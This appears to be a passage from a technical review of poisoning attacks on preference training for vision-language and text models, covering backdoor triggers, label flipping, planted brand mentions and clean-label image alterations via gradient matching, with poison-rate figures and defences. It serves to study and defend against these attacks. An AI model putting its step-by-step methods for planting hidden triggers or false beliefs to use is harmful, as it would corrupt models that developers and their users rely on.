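The most exposed pipelines use a model-written caption as the chosen answer and a corrupted copy of it as the rejected one. Suppose the captioner describes the altered statue as "a grey cat sitting in a park". A language model that is given only this text changes "cat" to "dog" to make the rejected answer. The cat caption becomes the chosen answer, and no labeller compares it with the picture.

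The resulting pair is wrong, but it may do less harm than it seems. DPO raises the probability of "cat" relative to "dog", and neither answer mentions a statue, so the pair doesn't directly teach the VLM to prefer "cat" to "statue". The harm is greater if the developer adds the second loss term, which raises the chosen answer's probability without comparing it to the rejected answer.

A false caption can also spread into questions and answers. Singla and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from PixelProse captions for 100 images, without seeing the images. People checked the results and found a little over 70% valid, even though nobody had attacked the captions. From the cat caption, such a model might write "What animal is in the park?" with the answer "A cat", and a later stage could use that as a trusted answer.

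An altered image does the most harm to preference data when the captioner misidentifies it but the VLM in training does not. For example, a captioner might label an altered picture of a statue as a cat. If the VLM uses the same image encoder, it already represents the statue as a cat, so training on an answer about a cat teaches it little. If its encoder still represents a statue, the pair trains it to call statues cats. Image generators are vulnerable for the same reason, because they learn from the picture through a different internal representation from the captioner's.

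Pipelines that rank several answers from the VLM being trained are partly protected against that case. A VLM that correctly identifies the statue will rarely write "cat". If the image fools the VLM every time, all the answers mention a cat and the ranking depends on other differences between them. The attack works best when the VLM is wrong only some of the time and the labeller prefers the wrong answers.

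A second labeller can reject the false caption only if it sees the image, correctly identifies what is in it, and is allowed to discard the pair. The pipeline in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), which prepares data for image search rather than for DPO, meets these conditions for only part of its output. For each of 500,000 web images, Qwen2-VL writes five correct short captions, five deliberately false ones and a paragraph. A second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, scores only the paragraph for accuracy, not the short captions. If the score is too low, Qwen2-VL tries again, up to three times. With an altered image, it would probably repeat its mistake, and the short captions would go unchecked even if it didn't.

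The mislabelling team came closest to testing a second labeller in an experiment where a CLIP model chose among captions from three captioners. They used images adapted to fool CLIP as well. When the caption with the highest CLIP score always won, it described the false subject 99% of the time, and the trained generator failed on 84% of requests. When the choice was more random, these figures fell to 38% and 60%. CLIP did much the same job here as in CLIP-DPO, and it made the results worse because the images fooled it along with the captioners.

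Altered images can also mislead larger multimodal judges, so adding one does not guarantee that wrong captions will be caught. The images had a low success rate on CogVLM, which the team thinks is because its image encoder differed more from the ones they had used to prepare the images. A second labeller from another company may still share an encoder with the captioner, so a developer should compare the encoders before treating the two models as independent.

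## Corrupted preference pairs in text-only models

Misleading a captioner or a labeller achieves little unless enough bad pairs reach the training run. Most research on how many are needed has used text-only models. These models learn from preference pairs in the same way as VLMs, so the experiments are a useful guide, although most of the models are now several years old.

### A backdoor through human feedback

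*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator working for a company that trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The annotator writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The company trains a reward model on all the annotators' preference pairs, then uses it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. If the attack works, the chatbot refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger.

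The researchers simulated this with 42,537 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. They added the trigger to a random subset of the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers, which makes this a dirty-label attack. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. After training on clean data, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the training pairs (about 212) were poisoned, this fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger but was above 74% for prompts without it.

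The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. For both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared only at a poison rate of about 5%, or about 2,100 pairs. A 3% attack was enough if it covered a single topic, murder, or if the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long, though the longer run produced a weaker backdoor than the 5% attack.

One likely reason is that the chatbot writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. If it never writes a harmful one, the corrupted reward model has nothing harmful to reward, just as a poisoned CLIP model cannot choose a false caption that no captioner has written. Rando and Tramèr also made the attack easier by assuming that the company reuses the annotator's prompts for reinforcement learning and that nobody checks the labels.

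Some newer training methods need no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and fixed rules score them. This method suits tasks such as arithmetic, where software can check the answer, better than open-ended descriptions of photographs.

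### Planted names and opinions

An attacker may want to influence a model's answers to all users, without relying on a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make models mention a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The researchers used a language model to write such answers, then added preference pairs that ranked them above ordinary answers and other pairs that discouraged mentions in the wrong tone. They added 3,500 pairs to one public dataset of 349,000 (1% of the clean set) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%).

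The model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the poisoned pairs picked the best one for further training. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that planted mentions had become more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Favourable mentions were easier to plant than unfavourable ones, and in ten of the twelve favourable cases they appeared in at least 95% of answers.

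The attacker controlled more than these poison rates suggest. The planted answers also made up 2.3% or 5.1% of the data for an earlier stage of ordinary fine-tuning, so the model was already generating some of them when the reward model began selecting among its answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select from the same answers, it picked few planted ones until those were in the majority. The researchers therefore suggest using different data sources for the two stages. The Portuguese pipeline AMALIA-VL instead took the prompts for its preference pairs from the data of the preceding stage.

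In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models trained with DPO. In 3% of the pairs, they added a short, ordinary question to the prompt as a trigger and worked a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, into the chosen answer. They measured how much more often each model used the name when the trigger was present than a clean model did. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5-14B.

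Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. Larger models were not reliably safer. The average increase fell from 67 points to 12 between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, but rose from 31 to 78 between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. The poison rate alone therefore poorly predicts whether an attack will succeed. Fu and colleagues report a log-linear relationship between poison rate and effect, meaning that the two form a straight line when one axis is logarithmic.

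### Poisoning DPO with 0.5% of the pairs

The studies by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues mostly poisoned pairs at random. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, asked whether an attacker could manage with fewer by choosing them carefully. They used the same Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr and the same method of adding a trigger and swapping the answers, but trained with DPO. They report that 0.5% of the pairs was enough, compared with at least 4% for the earlier training with a reward model. (Rando and Tramèr themselves put that figure at 5%.)

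In a preference set of 10,000 pairs, 0.5% is 50 pairs and 4% is 400. One person could easily write 50 pairs.

The table shows how much more harmful each model's answers were with the trigger than without it, as scored by a clean reward model after five passes through the data. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

| Model | 0.5%, random pairs | 0.5%, selected pairs | 1%, selected pairs | 4%, random pairs |
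|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Selection clearly helped. At 0.5%, random pairs did almost nothing, while selected pairs had between about half and four fifths of the effect of 4% random poison. When GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5, these two attacks scored almost the same, at 3.42 and 3.43. It took 1% selected poison to match or nearly match 4% random poison on all three models. On this evidence, each selected pair was worth about four to eight random ones. On Llama 2, however, a rate of 0.1% had no clear effect even with selected pairs.

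Pathmanathan and colleagues found that when pairs were poisoned at random, DPO needed about 4% to 5% of them poisoned, similar to training with a reward model. The eightfold difference from earlier work appeared only when they chose which pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr had tried something similar, poisoning the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness, but this made little difference to the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages, first a reward model and then the chatbot, gives some protection against this kind of selection.

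### Why some pairs matter more

DPO gives each pair a weight of β·σ(−βm), which grows as the margin m in favour of the chosen answer falls. A pair whose chosen and rejected answers have been swapped therefore has the most influence on training when the model has strongly learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data. Suppose β is 0.1 and training on clean data would give one pair a margin of 30 and another a margin of 0. Swapping the answers changes the first margin to −30, which gives that pair a weight of 0.1 × σ(3) = 0.095. The second margin stays at 0, so that pair's weight is 0.05.

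The attacker in Pathmanathan and colleagues' study uses this by training a model on the clean data and poisoning the pairs with the largest margins. But the weight cannot exceed β, twice its starting value, so it does not seem to explain the whole gain.

The direction of the pull matters too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked this out for a simplified "log-linear" model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns only how much each feature should count. Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss, which training follows downhill, changes as follows when the attacker swaps the pair:

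- The correct pair contributes −β·σ(−βm)·d.
- The swapped pair contributes +β·σ(βm)·d.
- Because σ(βm) + σ(−βm) = 1, the difference is exactly β·d, however far training has progressed.

In this simplified model, the margin also measures how far d points in the direction that training has moved the model. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins therefore pushes most strongly against what the model learned from the clean data. A real language model's features change as it learns, so the argument applies only roughly.

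Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried selecting pairs by the direction of their gradients alone. This beat random selection but not selection by margin. Spreading the poison evenly over different topics brought no further gain.

### What the attacker needs to know

To select pairs this way, an attacker needs the clean dataset and a copy of the model that the developer plans to train. The copy matters because models differ in which pairs have the largest margins. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues think an attacker might use one model to choose pairs for poisoning another, but they measured only the overlap and did not test such an attack.

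The attacker must also be able to edit prompts, because a backdoor needs a trigger. Without a trigger, the attack was far less efficient. On Mistral, poisoning a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%, and the researchers consider even 25% impractical. They conclude that developers should check whether anyone has tampered with the prompts. A developer who lets annotators choose between answers but not write or edit prompts therefore prevents the most efficient version of the attack.

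In an automatic multimodal pipeline, the publisher of a finished preference dataset is best placed to do this, and only needs to guess which model a developer will train. Someone who posts images on the web usually cannot see or choose among the finished pairs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three standard filters, based on unusual embeddings, unusual gradients and high losses, and all three missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when these had been deliberately selected, but worked poorly when they had been chosen at random.

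### Flipping fewer labels

An annotator who cannot edit prompts or answers can still swap the chosen and rejected labels. This is called label flipping, and studies of VLMs use it as a baseline for subtler attacks. Two recent papers look for the smallest number of flips needed to achieve a given result.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for a smaller set of label flips that has the same effect on a reward model. Such a set often exists because many different sets of labels produce the same reward model when the dataset is much larger than the model's number of features. The attacker can then choose the set that requires the fewest flips.

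They tested this on an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make models write longer answers. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, they needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, and on one of 73,907 pairs, 8% to 13% fewer. On the smallest, with 3,820 pairs, they needed just as many flips, because the models had more features than there were training pairs. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, but the version with fewer flips made them only 27% longer.

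The largest saving reduces the flip rate from 5% to about 3.5%, which is still around 5,600 flips in the largest dataset. In tests on artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The 7B version of Llama 2 has 4,096 features, so a set of 10,000 pairs would be well below that ratio. The attacker also needs to see the labelled dataset and know the reward model's features.

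Yang, Xu and Lai treat the problem as a search. Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount, so the attacker looks for a set of flips that add up to the desired change. The researchers tested two search methods on pairs from Reddit discussions. In one test, both methods found all seven flips hidden among 50 pairs, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond.

In these tests, however, the researchers first picked some flips and then had the attacker try to reproduce their effect, so they knew a solution existed. The results show that an attacker can quickly find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that a small set can produce a harmful model. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of a given size can reach a particular target. A developer could use these conditions to rule out some attacks, though the guarantee holds only for the simplified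 model.

Researchers have also begun to work on defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of label flips, including flips chosen by an attacker.

### Fraction or count

Most of these studies of preference data report the size of the attack mainly as the percentage of data poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that for other kinds of training, the number of poisoned samples matters far more than the percentage. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over 20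 times as much clean data as the smallest.

They found nearly the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from single good answers instead of pairs. In one experiment, a trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Rando and Tramèr, one of whom also worked on the later study, had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They found that two passes of reinforcement learning at a poison rate of 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, and inferred that the rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw. But the second pass repeated the prompts from the first, and the dataset size was fixed, so a higher rate also meant more poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that none of the earlier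 studies of backdoors in preference training tested how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

The table shows why the difference between the two rates matters in practice by converting them into numbers of pairs for a set of 10,000 pairs, the Anthropic dataset, and Kwai Keye-VL's 580,000-sample preference mix.

| Size of the preference set | 0.5% | 4% |
|---|---|---|
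| 10,000 | 50 | 400 |
| 42,537 | about 212 | about 1,700 |
| 580,000 | 2,900 | 23,200 |

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of corrupted pairs, each row applies to a dataset of that size. If it depends on the count, the middle row applies to all three. An attacker would then need about 212 selected pairs in either the small dataset, where they make up 2.1%, or the large one, where they make up less than 0.04%. A fixed count would therefore make small datasets harder to poison, and large ones easier, than a fixed fraction would.

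The number of poisoned pairs needed to plant a backdoor through DPO is likely to stay nearly constant as the dataset grows. DPO learns directly from the pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning learns from examples, and the trigger appears only in the poisoned pairs, so clean pairs do little to counteract what the model learns about it. Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern in contrastive models, where the number of poisoned pairs mattered much more than their share of the dataset.

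However, when Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests, they added harmless instructions as clean data and always kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. In the Anthropic dataset, by contrast, every clean pair teaches the model to avoid harm, so a larger set would also contain more pairs that counteract the attack. The German experiment partly weakens this objection, since all its clean examples had English answers and the number of poisoned examples required still hardly changed.

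The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, also affects how many poisoned examples are needed. In another test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The studies by Pathmanathan and colleagues and by Kusaka and colleagues used lower learning rates than the main Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, so the figure of 50 to 90 examples may be too low for DPO.

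For attacks without a trigger, the number of poisoned pairs needed probably grows with the dataset, because every relevant clean pair counteracts them. Yang, Xu and Lai prove that, in their simplified model, the attacker must flip at least |g|/(2β) pairs, where |g| is the size of the clean data's gradient at the model the attacker wants. That gradient is a sum over all the pairs, so ten times as much similar data makes both the gradient and the minimum number of flips about ten times as large. They also report that *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proved a similar result for attackers who add new pairs. With a trigger, clean pairs may contribute little to the part of the gradient that the attacker needs to overcome, in which case the minimum could stay low as the dataset grows.

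A direct test would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones. Until someone runs this test on preference data, a cautious developer can plan for the smaller of the two figures, which is 50 pairs in a set of 10,000 and about 212 in a set of 580,000.

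## Correct preference labels with altered images

Anyone who checked the swapped labels in the previous section would notice them. With images, an attacker can instead use clean-label poisoning, which changes only the pixels. Training on a true statement about one altered photograph then makes the model wrong about others. Chengtao Jian and Kai Yang showed in *DPOison-VL*, published in October 2026, that clean-label poisoning works against DPO. Similar attacks already existed for supervised fine-tuning.

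### Altered images in supervised fine-tuning

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) slightly altered photographs of Joe Biden so that a VLM's image encoder represented them much like photographs of Donald Trump. Each altered photograph kept a correct description that named Biden. A VLM trained on these examples learns to associate Trump-like features with the name "Biden", so it also identifies Trump as Biden in unaltered photographs.

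Xu and colleagues added altered images to 3,500 clean image descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the result. With 50 altered images, or 1.4% of the clean set, the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of test photographs. With the same number, it mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. They also made the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. The video-game result is weaker evidence, because a model trained only on clean data already gave that answer for about half of the test images.

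*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on fine-tuning at a poison rate of about 1%. Shadowcast had a 0% success rate on both models tested. The paper attributes this to the fact that the benchmark required swaps between different categories, while Shadowcast swaps one thing for a similar one, such as one politician for another. All the successful tests described below also stay within one category.

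The other attacks in the benchmark planted backdoors, and trigger words worked far more reliably than trigger images. When the attacker's goal was to make the model refuse to answer, trigger words worked almost every time. On LLaVA-1.5, a small patch in the image worked 0% of the time, and a pattern blended across the whole image worked 97% of the time. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 5% and 64%. When the trigger combined words with an image pattern, the models relied mostly on the words. An attacker who controls only images is therefore at a disadvantage, although *CBV* (2026) uses a diffusion model to blend a trigger's features into images while keeping their text correct.

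Ordinary errors have to be very common to do serious damage. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (Gou, Yang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to replace 60% of the answers in 100,000 fine-tuning examples with wrong ones. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 39.1. Disabling 1.4% of its weights raised the score to 57.1, close to the 59.3 of a model trained on 40,000 clean examples alone. The model had apparently learned to answer wrongly without losing much of its knowledge.

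Models trained on wrong answers also became better at recognising them. Gou and colleagues asked such models whether each answer in a half-corrupted dataset was correct, then kept the examples the model rated most likely to be correct. When the cutoff was set to keep a quarter of the clean examples, more than 90% of the examples kept were clean. A pair with an altered image would probably pass this check, because its answer is true.

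### A correct pair with a hidden purpose

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to call red traffic lights green. Jian and Yang's attack starts with a photograph of a green light and the question "What colour is the traffic light?" The chosen answer is "green" and the rejected answer is "red", so the pair is correctly labelled. The attacker then makes small changes to the photograph. After training, the model answers "green" when a user shows it an ordinary photograph of a red light with no trigger in it.

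The VLM itself wrote both answers in full sentences. The chosen answer describes a photograph of a green light, while the rejected answer describes one of a red light and may mention palm trees or a street sign that the altered photograph lacks. Using the model's own writing keeps the poisoned pairs similar in style to the on-policy pairs that developers prefer.

The attacker can add pairs to the training set but cannot change the clean pairs, the training procedure or the photographs that users supply later. They also have a copy of the model before DPO.

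### The two-level objective

Let s_red and s_green be the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the two answers for a photograph. The attacker collects photographs of red lights and measures

T = the average of (s_red − s_green) over those photographs

If T is positive, the model on average prefers the correct answer. If it is negative, the model prefers "green". The attacker's problem then has two levels:

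- **Upper level:** choose small pixel changes that make T as low as possible after training.
- **Lower level:** the developer trains the model with ordinary DPO on the clean and poisoned pairs together.

The attacker affects the lower level only through the altered pictures. An exact solution would require a full training run after every small change to the pixels. Jian and Yang avoid this by looking at a single training step. Let η be the size of the step, g_t the gradient of T, and g_c and g_p the gradients of the DPO loss on the clean and the poisoned pairs. A gradient points in the direction of fastest increase. After one step,

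T_after ≈ T_before − η (g_t · g_c + g_t · g_p)

The dot product g_t · g_p is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The attacker has no control over the clean pairs, so they alter the photographs to align g_p with g_t, a technique called gradient matching.

### Why matching gradients works

At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, β/2. A training step on the poisoned pair then moves the model's weights in the direction

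b = ∇ log π(green | altered photo) − ∇ log π(red | altered photo)

which makes "green" more likely than "red" for that photograph. A falsely labelled photograph of a red light would move the weights in the direction that makes "green" more likely for red lights. With an unaltered photograph of a green light, these two directions have little in common, and the model can learn that green lights are green without changing its mind about red ones. The attacker changes the pixels until the directions line up. Training on the true pair then changes the weights in much the same way as training on the false one.

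An invented model with two weights shows the effect. For each photograph, g is how strongly the model registers a green glow, and r is how strongly it registers a red one. The log-odds of answering "green" are w_g·g + w_r·r, where w_g starts at 2 and w_r at −2. A photograph of a red light has g = 0 and r = 1, so the model answers "green" with 12% probability. Each training step on a pair whose chosen answer is "green" adds 0.1g to w_g and 0.1r to w_r.

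| After 40 steps on | w_g | w_r | Chance of "green" for a red light | Chance of "green" for a green light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green-light photo (g = 1, r = 0) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 12% | over 99% |
| Altered green-light photo (g = 0.8, r = 0.6) | 5.2 | 0.4 | 60% | over 99% |

A person would see a green light in both photographs. The altered one also raises w_r, so the model starts to misjudge red lights but still judges green ones correctly.

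In this small model, the gradient depends only on the features the image encoder extracts, so Shadowcast's method of imitating another image's features would work just as well. In a real VLM, the gradient also depends on the later layers and the wording of both answers, which may be why imitating features hardly worked when Jian and Yang tried it on DPO.

Clean pairs that correctly describe red lights would push w_r back down. Jian and Yang derive a condition for training to reverse the model's preference that takes this into account. If a_c and a_p are the average pulls of a clean and a poisoned pair towards the wrong answer at the start, and κ is a threshold between them, the poison rate ρ must satisfy

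ρ > (κ − a_c) / (a_p − κ)

With the invented values κ = 1, a_p = 51 and a_c = 0, the condition requires a poisoning rate above 2%. If the clean pairs pull slightly the other way, with a_c = −1, it requires a rate above 4%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack could succeed at a lower rate, and the proof assumes a simpler training method than the one in the experiments. Neither the proof nor the experiments show whether the rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters more, because κ depends on how long training runs and the clean set always had the same size.

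### Results on Qwen3-VL-2B

The clean set contained 12,283 preference pairs on 5,392 images. For 5,172 of the pairs, the VLM wrote five descriptions of an image, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The other 7,111 were yes-or-no questions about objects, taken from the HA-DPO dataset. According to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), GPT-4 was used to find and correct hallucinations for that dataset with the help of detailed image annotations.

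Automatic pipelines therefore produced much of the clean data but none of the poisoned pairs, which the researchers added to the finished set. The clean set also made the attack fairly easy, because training on yes-or-no questions about objects seldom corrects a model that is wrong about the colour of a traffic light.

Jian and Yang trained four victim models: Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion. The three main tasks were to make a model identify Trump as Biden, call red cars blue and call red traffic lights green. The table gives attack success rates for the smaller Qwen model on 200 new photographs per task, averaged over three training runs. Poison rates are percentages of the clean set's size, so 2% is about 246 pairs and 5% is about 614.

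| Pairs added to the clean set | Trump named as Biden (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct labels, random noise in the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct labels, images that imitate features | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct labels, matched gradients, random choice of pairs | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Correct labels, matched gradients, best pairs | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
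| Swapped labels, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

In the random-noise control, correct pairs with noisy images had almost no effect, which shows that the particular pixel changes cause the result. Choosing the pairs with the strongest expected influence added only about six or seven percentage points. Selection mattered much more in the text-only DPO experiments, where the attacker could not tune each pair.

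Plain label flipping was slightly more effective on two of the three tasks, though the gap for traffic lights is only half a percentage point. The advantage of altering the images is that it had nearly the same effect while leaving every label correct.

The poisoned model still did well on the photographs that Jian and Yang used to measure clean accuracy. It recognised Biden in 86% of his photographs, compared with 88.5% after clean training, and its accuracy on blue cars and green lights rose from about 90% to over 97%. However, the attacker's answer is correct for these photographs, so a model that called every traffic light green would score 100% on the green lights. Two general benchmarks are better evidence that the damage was narrow. After the traffic-light attack, the model scored 37.8 on VizWiz, down from 37.9 before poisoning, and 56.9 on GQA, down from 57.6. Neither result rules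 out errors on closely related pictures, such as yellow cars or amber lights.

The claim that people would not notice the changes rests mainly on image-similarity formulas. The altered pictures scored 0.87 to 0.90 on a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The researchers also had GPT-6 Luna check whether the altered pictures still showed the same thing, but they did not report testing whether people could spot the changes.

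The red-car attack also needed several altered versions of the same photographs. Its roughly 614 poisoned pairs came from at most 232 photographs, so each photograph appeared at least 2.6 times on average. A developer who removed near-duplicates and kept one pair per photograph would cut the poison to at most 232 pairs, equal to 1.9% of the clean set's size. Jian and Yang did not test this filter, and it would help less against the other two attacks, which needed only about as many pairs as photographs.

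### Attacks on other models

A larger model was not reliably safer. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was more vulnerable than the smaller one to the red-car attack but less vulnerable to the traffic-light attack.

The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker prepared the images on a different model from the one being trained. Jian and Yang took pairs prepared on the smaller Qwen model and used them to train the other three. As a control, they trained each model on the same pairs with unaltered images, and the success rate never exceeded 0.5%. The table shows how many percentage points the alterations added to the success rate.

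| Victim model | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.0 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 58.5 |

The InternVL models often refuse to identify people, which probably held down their figures in the first column.

These results are a better guide to the risk for a large developer than the 98% in the main experiment. An attacker can realistically know the exact starting model when someone downloads a public VLM and runs DPO on it directly. But a developer who fine-tunes a model first starts DPO from weights that nobody else has, so the attacker must prepare the images on a similar public model and accept a lower success rate.

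Jian and Yang also repeated Shadowcast's junk-food task. At a poison rate of 2%, the smaller Qwen model gave the attacker's answer for 97% of test photographs, the larger one for 87% and InternVL3.5-8B for 48.5%. The paper gives no rate for unpoisoned models on this task, and they may already describe some junk food as healthy.

At a poison rate of 8%, all three main attacks remained effective when training continued for five passes through the data, although the red-car attack weakened somewhat after the second pass. Rewording the question about Trump changed the success rate by at most 8.5 percentage points.

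### Cropping, resizing and compression

A developer can process every image before DPO to try to disrupt the hidden changes. Jian and Yang tested two methods that take little compute on the smaller Qwen model. One randomly cropped or resized each poisoned image, and the other compressed it as a JPEG.

Neither cropping or resizing the images nor compressing them as JPEGs gave reliable protection. After cropping or resizing, the Trump attack still succeeded about 90% of the time at a poison rate of 3%, and the traffic-light attack succeeded about as often at 4%. JPEG compression largely stopped the red-car attack, even at higher poison rates. It also meant the traffic-light attack needed more poisoned pairs, but it had little effect on the Trump attack once the data contained a moderate number of them.

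Xu and colleagues had found similarly uneven results in supervised fine-tuning, where three of their four attacks survived JPEG compression. Both treatments can raise the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs, but a developer cannot know in advance whether compression will stop a particular attack. Filters for unusual image embeddings also missed most of the poisoned pairs.

Neither study tested purification with a diffusion model, which protected captioners much better than compression did. Purification could plausibly help here too, because the attack depends on exact pixel changes.

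### Pipelines that could write the rejected answer

Jian and Yang's attacker supplied whole preference pairs, as a dataset's publisher could. An attacker who only posts images on the web must rely on the pipeline to generate the rest of each pair.

The chosen answer is easy to obtain, because the models in the pipeline will describe the light as green if it still looks green to them in the altered photograph. The attack depends on an accurate labeller, since the pair works as planned only if its label is correct. A better judge therefore offers no protection against this attack, although it does against attacks that rely on false captions or swapped labels. The alterations might mislead the judge by accident, but Wang and colleagues note that judges score images in such different ways that many attacks built for other tasks fail against them.

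The rejected answer is harder to get. The attack on traffic lights needs a rejected answer that says "red", and pipelines differ in how often they would produce one.

Pipelines that insert an error into a trusted answer are good candidates for this attack. A language model that must change the colour in "The traffic light is green" has few plausible choices, the most obvious being "red". It would less often change a car from "blue" to "red", and might hardly ever replace Biden with Trump. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for questions about attributes. A language model sees the question and the correct answer, keeps the object and gives it a wrong attribute. These pairs improved results on every benchmark tested, so developers have good reason to adopt them. But the training images are generated, so an attacker could not poison them by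 posting photographs. The researchers plan to add real images.

Weakening the image can also produce the kind of error an attacker needs. Qiu and colleagues trained on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from either weakened images or inserted errors, so both methods work at a scale useful to an attacker.

The closest match is a pipeline that borrows the error from another picture. In Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Align*, the steps are as follows:

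1. A strong VLM writes the chosen answer and then blanks out the words that describe objects, attributes or relations.
2. The pipeline finds the most similar pictures in the training set, using the image encoder of the VLM that it will train.
3. A VLM fills in the blanks while looking at one of those pictures. If the new answer differs enough from the chosen one, it becomes the rejected answer. Otherwise the pipeline tries the next picture.

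For a photograph of a green traffic light, the similar pictures would probably include others, some red. The rejected answer would then describe a red light, as in *DPOison-VL*. A long description in which only the colour changed might be too similar to pass the test in the third step.

However, Xing and colleagues add a second training objective that would work against the attacker. It makes the chosen answer more likely for the original picture and less likely for the retrieved one. If the retrieved picture shows a red light, the model learns directly that "green" is wrong for it. This defence is promising because it supplies the clean evidence about red lights that the main experiment largely lacked, but nobody has tested whether it outweighs the poison.

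Pipelines that sample answers from the model are poor candidates for this attack. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) give the VLM a list of things visible in the picture, sample several descriptions, and have a larger model pick the best and the worst. A competent VLM would rarely call a clear green light red, especially when given such a list, so the rejected answer would usually contain some other mistake.

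Some pipelines produce only certain kinds of error. In *HII-DPO* (2026), the VLM writes both answers, and an object detector marks an answer as rejected if it names something the detector cannot find. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the VLM adds sentences about absent objects to its own answer, and the corrupted copy becomes the rejected one. Such pairs concern whether an object is present and would seldom contrast two colours. They might suit an attack that makes a model miss an object or report one that is absent, which Jian and Yang did not try. The self-injecting pipeline needs no image annotations, so web images could easily enter it.

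The attacker needs more than a suitable wrong answer. Each picture is tuned to the exact question and answers, and no experiment has measured how much of the effect remains when a pipeline words them differently. The attacker also needs many pictures in the preference set. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could cheaply buy 0.01% of an image list. A 2% poison rate is about 200 times that share, so the attacker would probably depend on a developer who selects images by topic, such as street scenes for a driving model.

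### No test of the whole chain

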